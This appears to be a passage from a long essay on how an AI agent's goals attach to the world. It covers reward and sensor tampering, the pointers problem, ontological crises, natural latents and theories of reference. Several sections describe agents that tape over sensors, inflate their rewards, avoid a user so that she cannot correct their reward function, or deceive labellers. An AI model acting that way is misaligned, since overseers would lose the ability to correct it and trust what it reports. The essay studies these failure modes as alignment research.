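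They propose to enforce this by restricting the agent's actions. The agent has one set of beliefs about which reward it will receive in a state, and another about which reward the state deserves, given what it knows about its goal. These beliefs differ when a sensor has been tampered with. An agent playing chess might be certain that a hacked sensor will report a win, but have no idea whether the position on the board is a win. The agent may choose only actions for which the two sets of beliefs match. Everitt and Hutter prove that with this restriction the agent's value depends only on the states it brings about and its present beliefs about the goal. Without the restriction, their learning agent assigns every action the same value as the reward agent does, so learning about the goal doesn't help. They leave open how to give the agent two sets of beliefs that reliably match when nobody has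 tampered with anything.

### Reward tampering

The later paper by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues brings these methods together and separates tampering with the reward function, the rule that assigns rewards, from tampering with its inputs. It uses a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function at first mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent visits the user, she corrects the reward function. The agent can also visit squares that change the rewards directly.

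An ordinary reward-maximising agent makes both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects both. Everitt and colleagues compare it with agents that use their present reward function to judge the future. At time *k*, such an agent maximises Σ R_k(*w*_t) over the coming steps instead of Σ R_t(*w*_t), where R_t is the reward function in force at time *t*. The second kind of agent gains nothing directly from increasing the rewards.

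But the agent may still care about its future reward function, because that function will guide its later actions. An agent that plans for this avoids the user as well as the squares, because if she corrected its reward function, it would start collecting diamonds, which are bad by its present standards. So it keeps the mistaken reward function and collects rocks. Another version plans as though its reward function will never change. It has no reason to avoid the user or to seek her out to prevent a correction, and in the example it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

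For both versions of the agent, these results assume that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the score it gives a state doesn't depend on what the reward function is at the time. For the version that anticipates its later behaviour, they also assume that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. The privacy assumption would fail if, for example, an agent changed its reward function to persuade others that it would cooperate.

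Present scoring alone doesn't deal with false inputs. In another version of the grid world, the agent can add fake diamonds to its observations, like pictures taped to its camera. Everitt and colleagues consider solving this with Hibbard's proposal, which they describe as rewarding the agent according to its beliefs about the underlying state. The fake diamonds then don't increase the reward if the agent still has accurate beliefs about where the real ones are. This is possible in the example because the agent starts with accurate observations and can later remove the pictures to see clearly again.

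All this is theory about incentives. Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams to show which variables an agent could gain by influencing. A diagram can rule out an incentive, but a path in it doesn't prove that one exists. The researchers define a reinforcement-learning agent as one that optimises a reward signal, and they leave aside the problem that a program trained with rewards may have learned to pursue something else. They call experiments on whether the designs work in practice an important next step.

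Rewarding beliefs also creates a problem of interpretation. One version of the agent's predictive model might represent 90% confidence that the valve is closed as the pair of numbers (0.9, 0.1). After further training, the model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the old encoding would then reward the agent for believing that the valve was open. Everitt and colleagues show that, under similar assumptions about privacy and with a fixed reward function, an agent can have no incentive to change its predictive model. Even then, the design works only if the reward function decodes the beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

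## What connects an internal variable to the thing it stands for

A robot that scores the states in its model turns the wheel instead of taping the sensor, because the model predicts that the tape would leave the valve open. Its utility formula gives a 1 when a variable in the model, *x*, = closed, but doesn't determine what *x* stands for. The robot has a world-directed goal if *x* stands for the valve's position, but if *x* stands for the sensor's reading, it has an observation-directed goal and will use the tape.

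### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes this difficulty for an agent that maximises expected utility, a simplified stand-in for a person. The agent has a causal model, which is a network showing how variables influence one another. It observes a few of these variables, such as the light reaching its eyes. Most are latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings, which it has to infer. People care mainly about latent variables, so their utility is mostly a function of them.

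They also care about the true values of these variables, not their own estimates. In Wentworth's example, an AI system shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In some of the worlds, a mass killing takes place in a distant country, but she ranks those worlds low only if the pictures include a news report about it. The system concludes that she wants to keep killings out of the news. She wanted fewer people to die, but the system has learned to raise her estimate of how good a world is.

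An agent may never estimate some of the variables it cares about. Wentworth compares this to *lazy evaluation* in programming, where a program computes a value only when it needs it. Suppose the agent's utility is a sum, *f*₁(*X*₁) + *f*₂(*X*₂) + …, and its present choice affects only *X*₃. It can compare its options by calculating *f*₃(*X*₃) for each and ignoring the other terms. A person can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about him. This is a problem for the view that goals are about beliefs, because the person has no belief about the stranger's happiness.

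### Ghosts and type errors

Suppose a person values the happiness of ghosts. She wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe they are. But there are no ghosts, so her model contains a variable that matches nothing in the world.

Because of cases like this, Wentworth calls it a *type error* to talk about someone's values being "actually satisfied". In programming, a type error occurs when a function receives the wrong kind of input, such as a word where it needs a number. A utility function takes as input the values of the variables in the agent's model, and the world is not a list of such values. To apply the function to the world, we need a translation *T* that turns each world state *w* into values for those variables. Then *u*(*T*(*w*)) makes sense, but the agent's model doesn't supply *T*. The *pointers problem* is to find out which things in the world, or in another agent's model,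 correspond to the agent's latent variables, and what "correspond" means.

Wentworth still wants to distinguish true satisfaction from estimated satisfaction, since otherwise an unreported killing would be no worse than peace. He thinks some latent variables have counterparts in the world. For example, trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

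From inside a model, a variable that stands for something real can look much like one that doesn't. Urbain Le Verrier twice used the same method to introduce an unseen planet as a latent variable. In 1846 he inferred one from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. In 1859 he inferred another, later named Vulcan, from irregularities in the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it doesn't exist, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with general relativity.

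The type error doesn't support the claim that goals are really about beliefs. We need the translation *T* to say that the robot's *belief* about the valve is true, just as we need it to say that its goal is met. A belief-directed goal needs a translation too. If a robot plans to be sure tomorrow that the valve is closed, its model has a variable for its own future belief, and something has to connect that variable to the right part of its memory. The predictive model that swapped (0.9, 0.1) for (0.1, 0.9) shows how such a connection can fail.

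The ghost example is also less troublesome if we say exactly what the person wants, because whether her goal is met then depends on what the world is like. A world without ghosts meets the goal that no ghost be unhappy, but not the goal that there be at least one happy ghost.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who wrote about "pointers" before Wentworth did, makes the example harder. He imagines someone whose reasons for being honest, working hard and not murdering her relatives all depend on keeping the ghosts of her ancestors happy. If she learned that there were no ghosts, she might not trust her first reaction and might want to think carefully about what to value instead. Neither she nor anyone trying to help her could work out what to do next from knowing whether her old goal was met.

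### Helping someone who has a different model

Demski also discusses depression, which people often talk about as a single hidden cause of low mood, poor sleep and other symptoms. Many psychologists think it is a group of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no separate thing causing them. The statistician Brian Everitt was wary of latent variables in general for a similar reason. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes his 1984 warning that they contain nothing beyond the observed variables and what the model specifies. On his view, "verbal ability" is shorthand for the correlations between certain tests.

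Suppose an AI system is helping a woman who wants to be free of "depression", but the system models the linked symptoms in detail and has no variable for depression. If it only convinced her that she had recovered, it would be serving a goal she doesn't have, namely to believe she has recovered. If it adopted her simpler model, it would lose the detailed knowledge that made it useful.

Wentworth would look for the best translation between the two models. Demski thinks a good translation may not exist, so he starts from what the person would accept. She might trust an expert psychiatrist more than herself to judge how depressed she is. In her own model, the psychiatrist's estimate is then closely correlated with the true value of the latent variable. Demski suggests that an AI system should use models that she believes track the truth in this way. It shouldn't try to correlate with her own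 estimate, because it could increase that correlation by fooling her.

For the same reason, Demski wants the system to use the person's *prior* as well as her utility function. Her prior is the set of probabilities she starts from, and it determines how she would respond to evidence. If she would come to trust a machine-learned model after seeing how well it predicts, a system with her prior would trust it too, so using her prior loses nothing. If she wouldn't, then from her point of view a system that relies on the model is pursuing the right goal with beliefs she has reason to reject. Demski means the prior people would endorse on reflection, not the one they show in their behaviour. This answers the objection that many human beliefs are irrational, but finding out what people would endorse may be no easier than finding out what their variables stand for.

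Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, raises a puzzle about this proposal in a review of *The Pointers Problem*. If the person already acts almost optimally given their prior, how could a system with the same prior do better? Kosoy answers that the system can have different sensors and ways of acting. She counts access to a programmable computer as one of these, so a system that can calculate more also has an advantage.

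### A fixed core that richer models refine

Kosoy's main criticism is that Wentworth treats the person's model as fixed, although people learn. She proposes a utility function defined from the start for every model the agent might come to accept.

The agent starts with a simple *base ontology*, a model with a set of states *S*₀ and a reward *r* for each state. Every hypothesis it considers is a more detailed model with its own states *S* and an interpretation map *ι* from *S* to *S*₀. Under this map, a detailed state and its simple counterpart must change over time in compatible ways. The reward for a detailed state *s* is *r*(*ι*(*s*)).

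For the valve robot, the base ontology could have two states, "open" and "closed", and some loose rules about how turning the wheel affects the valve. One hypothesis might describe the valve by the exact angle of its disc, and another might add the wear on its seal. Each hypothesis comes with a map that defines which of its detailed states count as closed. The robot can change its mind about how valves work without changing its goal, because it never has to translate the goal after learning something new. Kosoy lets the base ontology specify a range of probabilities for each change of state, rather than the exact probabilities of an ordinary POMDP, to leave room for many possible worlds.

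The base ontology can never change. If it had only the states "ghosts happy" and "ghosts unhappy", every hypothesis would have to map a world without ghosts onto one of them. The designer can add a state for "no ghosts", but only if she thinks of it beforehand. Two hypotheses can also make the same predictions but use different maps, and the agent could not then tell from any observation which map to use. Kosoy mentions this kind of ambiguity as a question her proposal leaves open.

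### Rewards that the agent doesn't perceive

*Reinforcement Learning with Imperceptible Rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies how an agent could learn to pursue a reward that it never observes. In one example, Alice, who lives in Dominica, donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa, but she will probably never see the result.

We could replace such a reward with the agent's own expectation of it, given everything it has observed. This preserves expected utility, so the agent has no reason to act differently. But it changes the agent's *regret*, which is how much worse the agent does than one that knew the true environment from the start. Suppose a robot can turn an unmarked wheel left or right, and one direction closes a valve while the other opens it. The robot can never observe any effect, so it gives each direction a probability of 0.5 of closing the valve. If the reward is 1 for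 a closed valve and 0 for an open one, the robot's expected score is 0.5. An informed agent would score 1, so the robot's regret is 0.5. If the reward is instead the robot's own expectation, both directions are worth 0.5 whichever way the wheel works, and the regret is 0. We can say that the robot could have done better only if the reward is for a closed valve.

The robot with the unmarked wheel can never learn its task. Kosoy therefore lets rewards depend only on differences that the agent could in principle detect by acting and observing the results. She proves that every reward function of this kind has an experiment that estimates the current reward correctly on average.

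The experiment may interfere with the agent's goal. In her example, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to see the metal, but opening it makes the tools inside move chaotically and ruin the work. To have any paperclips, the agent must keep the shutter closed most of the time, so it spends most of its effort on paperclips it can't see.

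This condition also excludes some goals. If the happiness of ghosts made no difference to any possible observation, no reward function of this kind could depend on it. Kosoy acknowledges a problem with self-sacrifice. A robot bodyguard might have to step in front of a bullet to save someone, but her definition of a state depends on what the agent could later observe, and a destroyed robot observes nothing. She considers several extensions, one of which permits unobservable rewards but gives up the guarantee that the agent can learn. The customer who will die before her plaque is launched has a goal that needs an extension like this.

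### Connections that a designer stipulates

Kosoy's rewards and Wentworth's utility function both depend on an existing connection between the goal and the right part of the world. In a BDI program, the designer makes this connection by writing perception code that adds *closed* to the belief base after certain readings. The word "closed" is only for human readers. If somebody replaced it with *q17* throughout the program, the robot would behave the same. Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that AI researchers misled themselves with names like this. He suggested calling a procedure G0034 instead of UNDERSTAND, to see whether anyone would still believe it understood.

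The designer built the sensor to show the valve's position, so her intention gives us a reason to call a jammed reading an error. But her intention only covers cases she thought about. If a worn seal lets water through a valve that is turned fully shut, the perception code will still either add *closed* or not, even though nobody has decided whether such a valve counts as closed.

A designer can't write this code for a model that doesn't exist yet. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. In chess, the designer knows the whole environment and can define the goal in terms of a finished model. If she knows nothing about the environment, she can't define a model-based goal at all. The physical world lies in between. There the designer gives the agent a *specification*, such as a text description, a picture or a table of numbers, to match to its learned model. His example is a utility of 1 when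 John Smith is healthy. The agent has to find the part of its model that represents John Smith, then the part that represents his health.

The specification can match nothing, or more than one thing. In the small world from Hibbard's proof about the delusion box, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed". This picks out *r* because the learned model contains only one unobserved variable. If it contained two, the agent wouldn't know which to use. Similarly, "whatever stops the water in this pipe" could match the valve, a pump or a blockage. Hibbard accepts that an agent might fail at this point, or keep learning in the hope of finding a match. He also expects the match to change as the model improves. His proof assumes a method for finding the right match.

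Hibbard points out that goals about observations have the same problem, because a designer who knew nothing about the environment couldn't say which observations to reward. A designer who rewards the reading "closed" relies on knowing how the sensor is connected to the valve.

### Connections learned from labelled examples

A designer who can't describe what she wants may be able to give examples of it. Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, considers training a system to build bridges by showing it situations that people have labelled as bridge-building or not.

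A system that learned to classify its observations could satisfy the goal of building a bridge by playing a video of one being built in front of its camera, and the designer couldn't label every such trick in advance. In a better design, the system learns a model of the physical world and then learns to classify states of that model, so it should reject any trick that doesn't produce a bridge. If the model changes, the system can relearn the classification from the original examples.

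Demski objects that a different concept fits the examples at least as well. Every example of bridge-building in the training data is also a situation that somebody labelled as bridge-building, so the system could learn "what was labelled a bridge in the training data" instead of "a bridge". More examples cannot correct this, because the designer would need a situation that is both labelled as a bridge and not labelled as one to rule out the wrong concept.

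Labelling mistakes make a wrong concept that predicts them fit the data better than the right concept. Suppose the labellers get 3% of the examples wrong. A system that has learned the right concept has to treat those labels as random errors, which takes about 0.19 extra bits of information per example, or about 19 bits over 100 examples. A system that selects the shortest explanation of its data will therefore choose the right concept only if that concept can be stated in at least 19 fewer bits than the wrong one. With 1,000 examples the difference must be about 194 bits, so more data with the same error rate gives the wrong concept a greater advantage. If every label is correct, both concepts fit perfectly, and the system chooses the simpler one.

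Another concept that fits every label is "whatever causes a person to apply this label". A system that learned this concept could gain by deceiving the labellers.

Demski suggests asking people to judge made-up cases, including some in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything, such as a bridge in a world without people. For this to work, the system has to describe its hypotheses in a form that people can understand, which Demski regards as a hard problem in itself. People's answers about imaginary worlds are also new labels, so they help only if the system treats them as criticism of its hypothesis. If it treats them only as more data to fit, it can still learn "what people say about these cases" instead of the concept they mean.

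### Causal history and function

Philosophers have long asked what makes a word or thought stand for one thing rather than another. Many think this depends partly on things outside the person's head.

In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could have been in the same internal state while thinking "I want some water". Putnam argued that they were thinking about different liquids, because each had learned the word from the liquid around her. Similarly, two identical robots assigned to different valves can store the same sentence, but closing one valve satisfies only one robot's goal. If Putnam is right, the contents of an agent's memory alone don't determine what would satisfy its goals.

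Saul Kripke made a related argument about names in lectures in 1970. Suppose most people believe only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but an unknown man named Schmidt really proved it. People who say that Gödel proved it would still be talking about Gödel, and what they say would be false. Kripke explains that they refer to Gödel because somebody once gave him the name and others passed it on. This helps agents with poor models, because an operator can point to a valve and call it "valve 7", and the robot's goal can then concern that valve even if most of its beliefs about the valve are false.

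Causal history can't give "ghost" a referent if nobody has ever encountered a ghost. It can also leave too many candidates, which philosophers call the *qua problem*. When the operator points to the valve, she is also pointing to a wheel, a piece of brass and a section of pipe, and only her understanding of what she is naming can determine which of these she means.

These theories also have to explain how a symbol can be wrong. In 1981 Fred Dretske proposed that a signal carries the information that *p* only if *p* is certain given the signal. By this standard, if a sensor sometimes jams, its reading "closed" carries at best the information that the valve is closed *or the sensor has jammed*. If the robot's belief meant that, it would be true even when the valve was open and the sensor had jammed, so the robot wouldn't have made a mistake. This is known as the *disjunction problem*.

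Dretske later argued that a state represents whatever it has the *function* of indicating. A broken fuel gauge, for example, still has the function of indicating fuel. Ruth Millikan developed another functional theory, based on how a creature uses its representations. A frog will snap at any small dark thing that moves past it, including a pellet thrown by an experimenter. Frogs have this reflex because many of the things their ancestors snapped at were food, so Millikan would say that the frog's internal signal means food and the frog has misrepresented the pellet.

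On this theory, what the robot's belief means depends on what the belief is for. Suppose a repair program opens the pipe whenever the robot believes that the valve is closed. Past repairs went well because the valve was closed, whatever the sensor read. The belief therefore means that the valve is closed, and the robot at the open valve is mistaken.

Functional theories also don't fully settle what a belief means. The repairs also went well because there was no water in the pipe, so perhaps the belief means that the pipe is dry. Another problem comes from Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment, in which lightning happens to produce Swampman, an exact copy of a man. Swampman has no evolutionary or personal history, so if content depends on history, he at first has no thoughts about anything, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

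A trained system's history includes its training. Suppose the trainers rewarded a robot whenever the sensor read "closed", and the sensor never jammed. The robot's habits then survived both because they closed valves and because they produced that reading. This is like Demski's bridge case, with rewards in place of labels. Training could separate the two explanations if it included jammed sensors and rewarded the robot according to the valve's actual position.

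Even a correct theory of content wouldn't help the robot at the open valve discover its mistake, because the robot would still have only its readings to rely on.

### When the model is replaced

An agent may also stop using the model in which its goal was defined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. It can't plan until it works out what its goal means in the new model, a problem de Blanc calls an *ontological crisis*.

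Observation-directed goals still apply after such a change, because the set of possible observations stays the same. De Blanc rejects this solution because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment, and observations are only a proxy for those effects.

His own method compares the structure of the two models. He looks for a map from new states to old ones, and another back, that let him use each model to predict what the other would predict. In his example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

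A computer search matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, the new second place to the old second, and the new fourth place to the old third. The new middle place has no exact counterpart, so the resulting map divides it almost equally between the old second and third places. De Blanc uses this map to translate the agent's goal and gets the expected answer, that the agent should stand at the new right end. The table also shows how the same map would translate the goal of standing in the third place.

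| Goal in the four-place model | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand in place 4, the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand in place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

In the old corridor, which had four places, place 3 was both the third from the left and the second from the right. In the new corridor, these are different places, and the map gives full value to the second from the right and about half to the third from the left. Nothing in the agent's old goal supports this choice, because the agent had no reason to choose between the two descriptions when they picked out the same place.

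De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions. The map also has to send every new state to some mixture of old states, so if every state in the old model contained ghosts, the map would assign a level of ghostly happiness to a world without ghosts. Wentworth would prefer a method that reports an error when something in the old model has no counterpart in the new one.

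### Concepts that different models share

Some recent work asks when different models are bound to contain the same variable. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

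- **Mediation:** Once we know the variable, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. The variable accounts for the whole connection between them.
- **Redundancy:** We can work out the variable from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. We can estimate it by measuring either of two separate regions of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one region gives us almost no further information about the other.

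Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is natural, Bob's latent variable determines it, provided that his also accounts for the whole connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂. Alice's variable consists of information that both observables contain, and whatever accounts for their connection must include that information. They also prove that only natural variables have this guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent variable, so Alice's variable must be something that he could work out from either. Both results hold approximately when the conditions do.

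The valve example shows that the natural latent depends on the choice of observables. Suppose the valve is equally likely to be open or closed, and the sensor has a 5% chance of being jammed at "closed" from the start but is otherwise perfectly accurate. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two sets of readings from this sensor, the natural latent is "the valve is closed or the sensor is jammed", which is Dretske's disjunction. The valve's position is not a natural latent, because the readings don't determine it.

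Now let *X*₁ be the sensor readings and *X*₂ a look at whether the pipe is dry, and suppose that the pipe is dry exactly when the valve is closed. The valve's position accounts for the whole connection between them. Looking at the pipe determines the position exactly, while the sensor readings leave about 0.145 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. The position is therefore roughly a natural latent, and would be an exact one if the sensor never jammed. A second kind of evidence makes the robot's verdicts reliable and also helps to make its variable stand for the valve rather than the state of the sensor.

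The theorem is about translation between models, but it has a consequence for the world if the robot's predictions are accurate. The physical causes that connect the sensor to the pipe also account for the connection, so they determine the robot's variable, at least approximately. Variables of this kind therefore have a translation *T* from world states to the model, which was missing in Wentworth's type error.

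The translation can still be unwelcome. Suppose a person wants a ghost to be happy, and infers that it is restless from creaking in the attic or a draught on the stairs, which always occur together. If wind causes both, her variable corresponds to the wind. She probably wouldn't accept calm weather as what she wanted for the ghost.

There may also be too many natural latents. Robert Adragna points out in a forum comment that a collection of dogs has the latent "dog", but its subsets also have latents, such as one for grey dogs with three legs. The theorem establishes which variables translate between models, but not which of them a system will learn. Wentworth and Lorell expect, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that systems with limited capacity will favour natural latents because these carry only the information needed to connect the observables.

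It is also uncertain how many of the things people care about are natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) observes that work on the subject keeps using gases, dogs and trees as examples and rarely considers friendship, loyalty or goodness. By its definition, a concept binds to reality if it maps onto things in the world reliably enough to give good predictions about new cases. It lists concepts to test the mathematics on, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness, but doesn't yet work through them. One reader doubts that even "chair" would pass, since rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats may have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Another asks whether an ant trap is dishonest, and suspects that honesty applies only between agents that communicate with each other.

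It is also difficult to find a concept inside a trained system. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tests methods that divide a neural network's internal activity into separate features. Each feature typically responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Changing a single feature often affected several concepts, even in idealised conditions. So an engineer who found a feature that was active whenever a valve was closed would have good evidence of a correlation, but she couldn't assume that a goal attached to that feature would be only about the valve.

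## Agents with no explicit beliefs

The question of what an internal variable stands for may seem to arise only for agents that have such variables. A thermostat keeps a room warm without using sentences, probabilities or a model of the room. If it counts as an agent, perhaps an agent can avoid judging success by its beliefs by having no beliefs.

### A thermostat and a candle

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as its temperature changes. When the room cools below the temperature on the dial, known as the *set point*, the strip touches an electrical contact and the heater comes on. The warm air then heats the strip until it bends away from the contact and the heater turns off.

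A simple thermostat compares the state of its sensor, a bimetallic strip, with the set point, so the room affects the switch only through the strip. If somebody holds a candle under the strip, the heater stays off however cold the room gets.

The thermostat is in the same position as the two robots with jammed sensors. If a cold room with a candle bends its metal strip as much as a warm room does, the thermostat will respond the same way to both at any set point.

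In 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that we can ascribe beliefs even to thermostats, such as the belief that the room is too cold. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the temperature changes and switches the heating on or off. If the bend counts as a belief, the thermostat does judge by its beliefs, but only in the sense that its behaviour depends on its internal state. If the bend doesn't count, a device can pursue a goal without beliefs, though a nearby candle can still make it turn the heating off in a cold room.

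The thermostat recovers from the mistake more easily than a BDI program because it never records success or drops its goal. When the candle is gone, the strip cools and the heater comes on again. The robot that finds water on the floor needs an extra rule to make it go back to the valve.

### Robots that look again

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built similar but more complicated machines. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks 1991) describes mobile robots that moved around ordinary offices without supervision. He divided each robot's control system into layers that run at the same time, each connecting perception directly to action.

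The lowest layer of one of Brooks's robots kept it from hitting things by moving it away from whatever its sonar detected. Brooks got this layer working first, then added a second that made the robot wander by choosing a new random heading every ten seconds or so. A third layer made the robot look for distant places and steer towards them, overriding the random headings. The lowest layer kept working throughout, so the robot didn't have to revise a plan to avoid a person who stepped in front of it.

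Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at a table again doesn't need to store a description of it, which may be out of date. Unlike the hungry cat, a robot whose eating layer responded only to food in front of its sensors wouldn't "eat" from an empty table.

Looking again helps only if a working sensor can detect the relevant fact. A Brooks-style robot that turned a wheel whenever it heard running water would stop turning it if its microphone failed. It would also need some internal state to deal with a valve in another room. Brooks's third layer had internal state, since it kept track of how far the robot had travelled towards the place it had chosen.

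Brooks's robots had no *central* representation, which he distinguishes from having no representation at all. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later complaint that critics took him to be advocating "absolutely no representation". Because the robots had no central store of beliefs or goals, they didn't test whether a goal had been achieved as BDI agents do, but their behavior still depended on sensor input.

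### Knowledge without stored sentences

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, who later worked on the belief-space planner, took a different approach. They kept the idea that a machine can know things but gave up the idea that it must store them. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasts his account with the usual one, on which a machine knows a fact if it has stored a sentence for that fact or can derive one from other stored sentences. In *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986), knowledge is instead a correlation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment. This is the *situated automata* approach:

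A machine in state *m* knows that *p* if *p* is true in every possible situation in which the machine is in state *m*.

Suppose the valve robot has two one-bit registers. The first is 1 when the sensor reads "closed", and the second is 1 when the sensor has passed a self-test. The designer works out that only four situations are possible:

| Valve | Sensor | Reading register | Self-test register |
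|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Working | 1 | 1 |
| Open | Working | 0 | 1 |
| Closed | Jammed at "closed" | 1 | 0 |
| Open | Jammed at "closed" | 1 | 0 |

The reading register is 1 in three of the situations, and the valve is open in one of them. A 1 in this register therefore carries only the information that the valve is closed or the sensor has jammed. A 1 in the self-test register carries the information that the sensor is working. Both registers are 1 only in the first situation, so a robot in that state knows that the valve is closed, although neither register alone carries this information.

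The robot can have a circuit that stops the motor when both registers contain 1, without inferring anything or storing the sentence "the valve is closed". The designer does the reasoning beforehand, by proving that both registers can contain 1 only when the valve is closed.

Knowledge of this kind satisfies a logic called S5. Its axioms include the two about self-knowledge in KD45, the logic of belief, but S5 also has the axiom

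K*p* → *p*,

which means that whatever the machine knows is true. Rao and Georgeff had to add a similar axiom, BEL(*φ*) ⊃ *φ*, as an extra assumption about competent agents. Here it follows from the definition. The machine's actual situation is one of the possible situations in which it is in its present state, so anything true in all of them is true in the actual one.

The proof relies on the designer's list of possible situations. If the sensor can also jam in a way that the self-test doesn't detect, both registers can contain 1 at an open valve, and the robot will stop there with water still running through the pipe. By the definition, the robot doesn't have false knowledge, because it never knew that the valve was closed. The designer was wrong to say that it did.

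Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) point out in *What Can Machines Know?* that other properties of this kind of knowledge also depend on assumptions about the system, such as whether it is deterministic. They call the notion external because it is a tool for someone analysing the machine. The machine doesn't consult the list of situations when it acts.

### Programs that test for knowledge

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi later worked with Yoram Moses on *knowledge-based programs*, which contain instructions of the form "if you know that *p*, do *a*". In a standard example, a sender must send one bit over a line that sometimes loses messages. The sender keeps sending the bit until it knows that the receiver knows the bit.

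No computer can run this instruction directly, so a programmer has to find an ordinary test that succeeds exactly when the sender has the required knowledge. Usually, the receiver sends an acknowledgement after it gets the bit, and the sender stops when the acknowledgement arrives. This works if the line can lose messages but never delivers one that wasn't sent, because an acknowledgement can then arrive only if the receiver has the bit.

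What an agent knows depends on which situations are possible, and these depend partly on the agent's program. Some knowledge-based programs therefore have no implementation. Suppose a robot is told to "turn the wheel at noon if you know that you won't turn it at noon". If the program never turns the wheel, the robot knows this and should turn it. If the program does turn the wheel, the robot doesn't know that it won't, so the instruction gives it no reason to turn it. If we change "won't" to "will", there are two implementations, one that turns the wheel and one that doesn't.

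A BDI program tests whether *closed* follows from its stored beliefs, while a knowledge-based program tests whether the robot knows the valve is closed. The table compares the two tests when the sensor reads "closed" and there is no self-test.

| Assumption about the sensor | Belief test | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| The designer assumes it can't jam, and it can't | The robot stops with a true belief | The robot stops and knows that the valve is closed |
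| The designer assumes it can't jam, but it has jammed at an open valve | The robot stops with a false belief | The robot stops but doesn't know that the valve is closed |
| The designer allows for jams | The robot stops if its perception code still adds *closed* after one reading | The reading isn't enough, so the robot keeps going |

In the second row, the two robots may contain identical code. The BDI program still meets its specification, because the robot should stop when it believes the valve is closed, and it does believe this. The knowledge-based program no longer meets its specification, because the robot stops without knowing that the valve is closed. Engineers can therefore use a knowledge test to judge that the program has failed, but the test doesn't help the robot notice the failure.

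In the third row, the knowledge test requires the designer to add other evidence, such as a flow meter. But almost any real instrument can fail, and if the designer lists every possible fault, the robot may never know that the valve is closed, and so may never stop. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's planner avoids this problem by accepting a stated risk of error.

### Behaviour as the control of perception

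Situated automata tie a machine's states to the world. William Powers took nearly the opposite view in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), arguing that organisms act to control what they perceive. According to his *perceptual control theory*, an organism compares a perceptual signal with an internal reference value and acts to reduce the difference. For example, a driver turns the wheel by different amounts in different winds to keep her view of the car's position in the lane about the same.

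We can use a heater with adjustable power to show how this works. Let *T* be the room's temperature, *d* the temperature it would have without heating, *r* the reference value and *n* any error in the sensor. The sensor's reading is *T* + *n*. If the heater raises the temperature by *G* times the difference between *r* and the reading, the room settles at

*T* = (*G*(*r* − *n*) + *d*) / (1 + *G*).

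In the rows below, *r* = 20 °C and *G* = 99. The first two rows show what happens when the weather changes, and the third shows what happens when a candle adds 10 degrees to the reading.

| Temperature without heating | Sensor error | Room temperature | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 0 | 19.85 °C | 19.85 °C |
| −5 °C | 0 | 19.75 °C | 19.75 °C |
| 5 °C | 10 degrees | 9.95 °C | 19.95 °C |

The heater almost completely cancels a 10-degree change in outdoor temperature, but a 10-degree sensor error makes the room almost 10 degrees colder. Increasing *G* doesn't help, because it brings the reading closer to 20 °C. Powers's description is accurate for this device, which controls the reading and controls the room temperature only as long as the reading is right.

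Powers proposed a test for what an agent controls. The experimenter guesses a variable, disturbs it and sees whether the agent cancels the disturbance. With a thermostat, opening a window doesn't show whether the controlled variable is the room's temperature or the sensor's reading, since the heater keeps both steady. Holding a candle under the sensor shows that it is the reading, which stays near 20 °C while the room cools.

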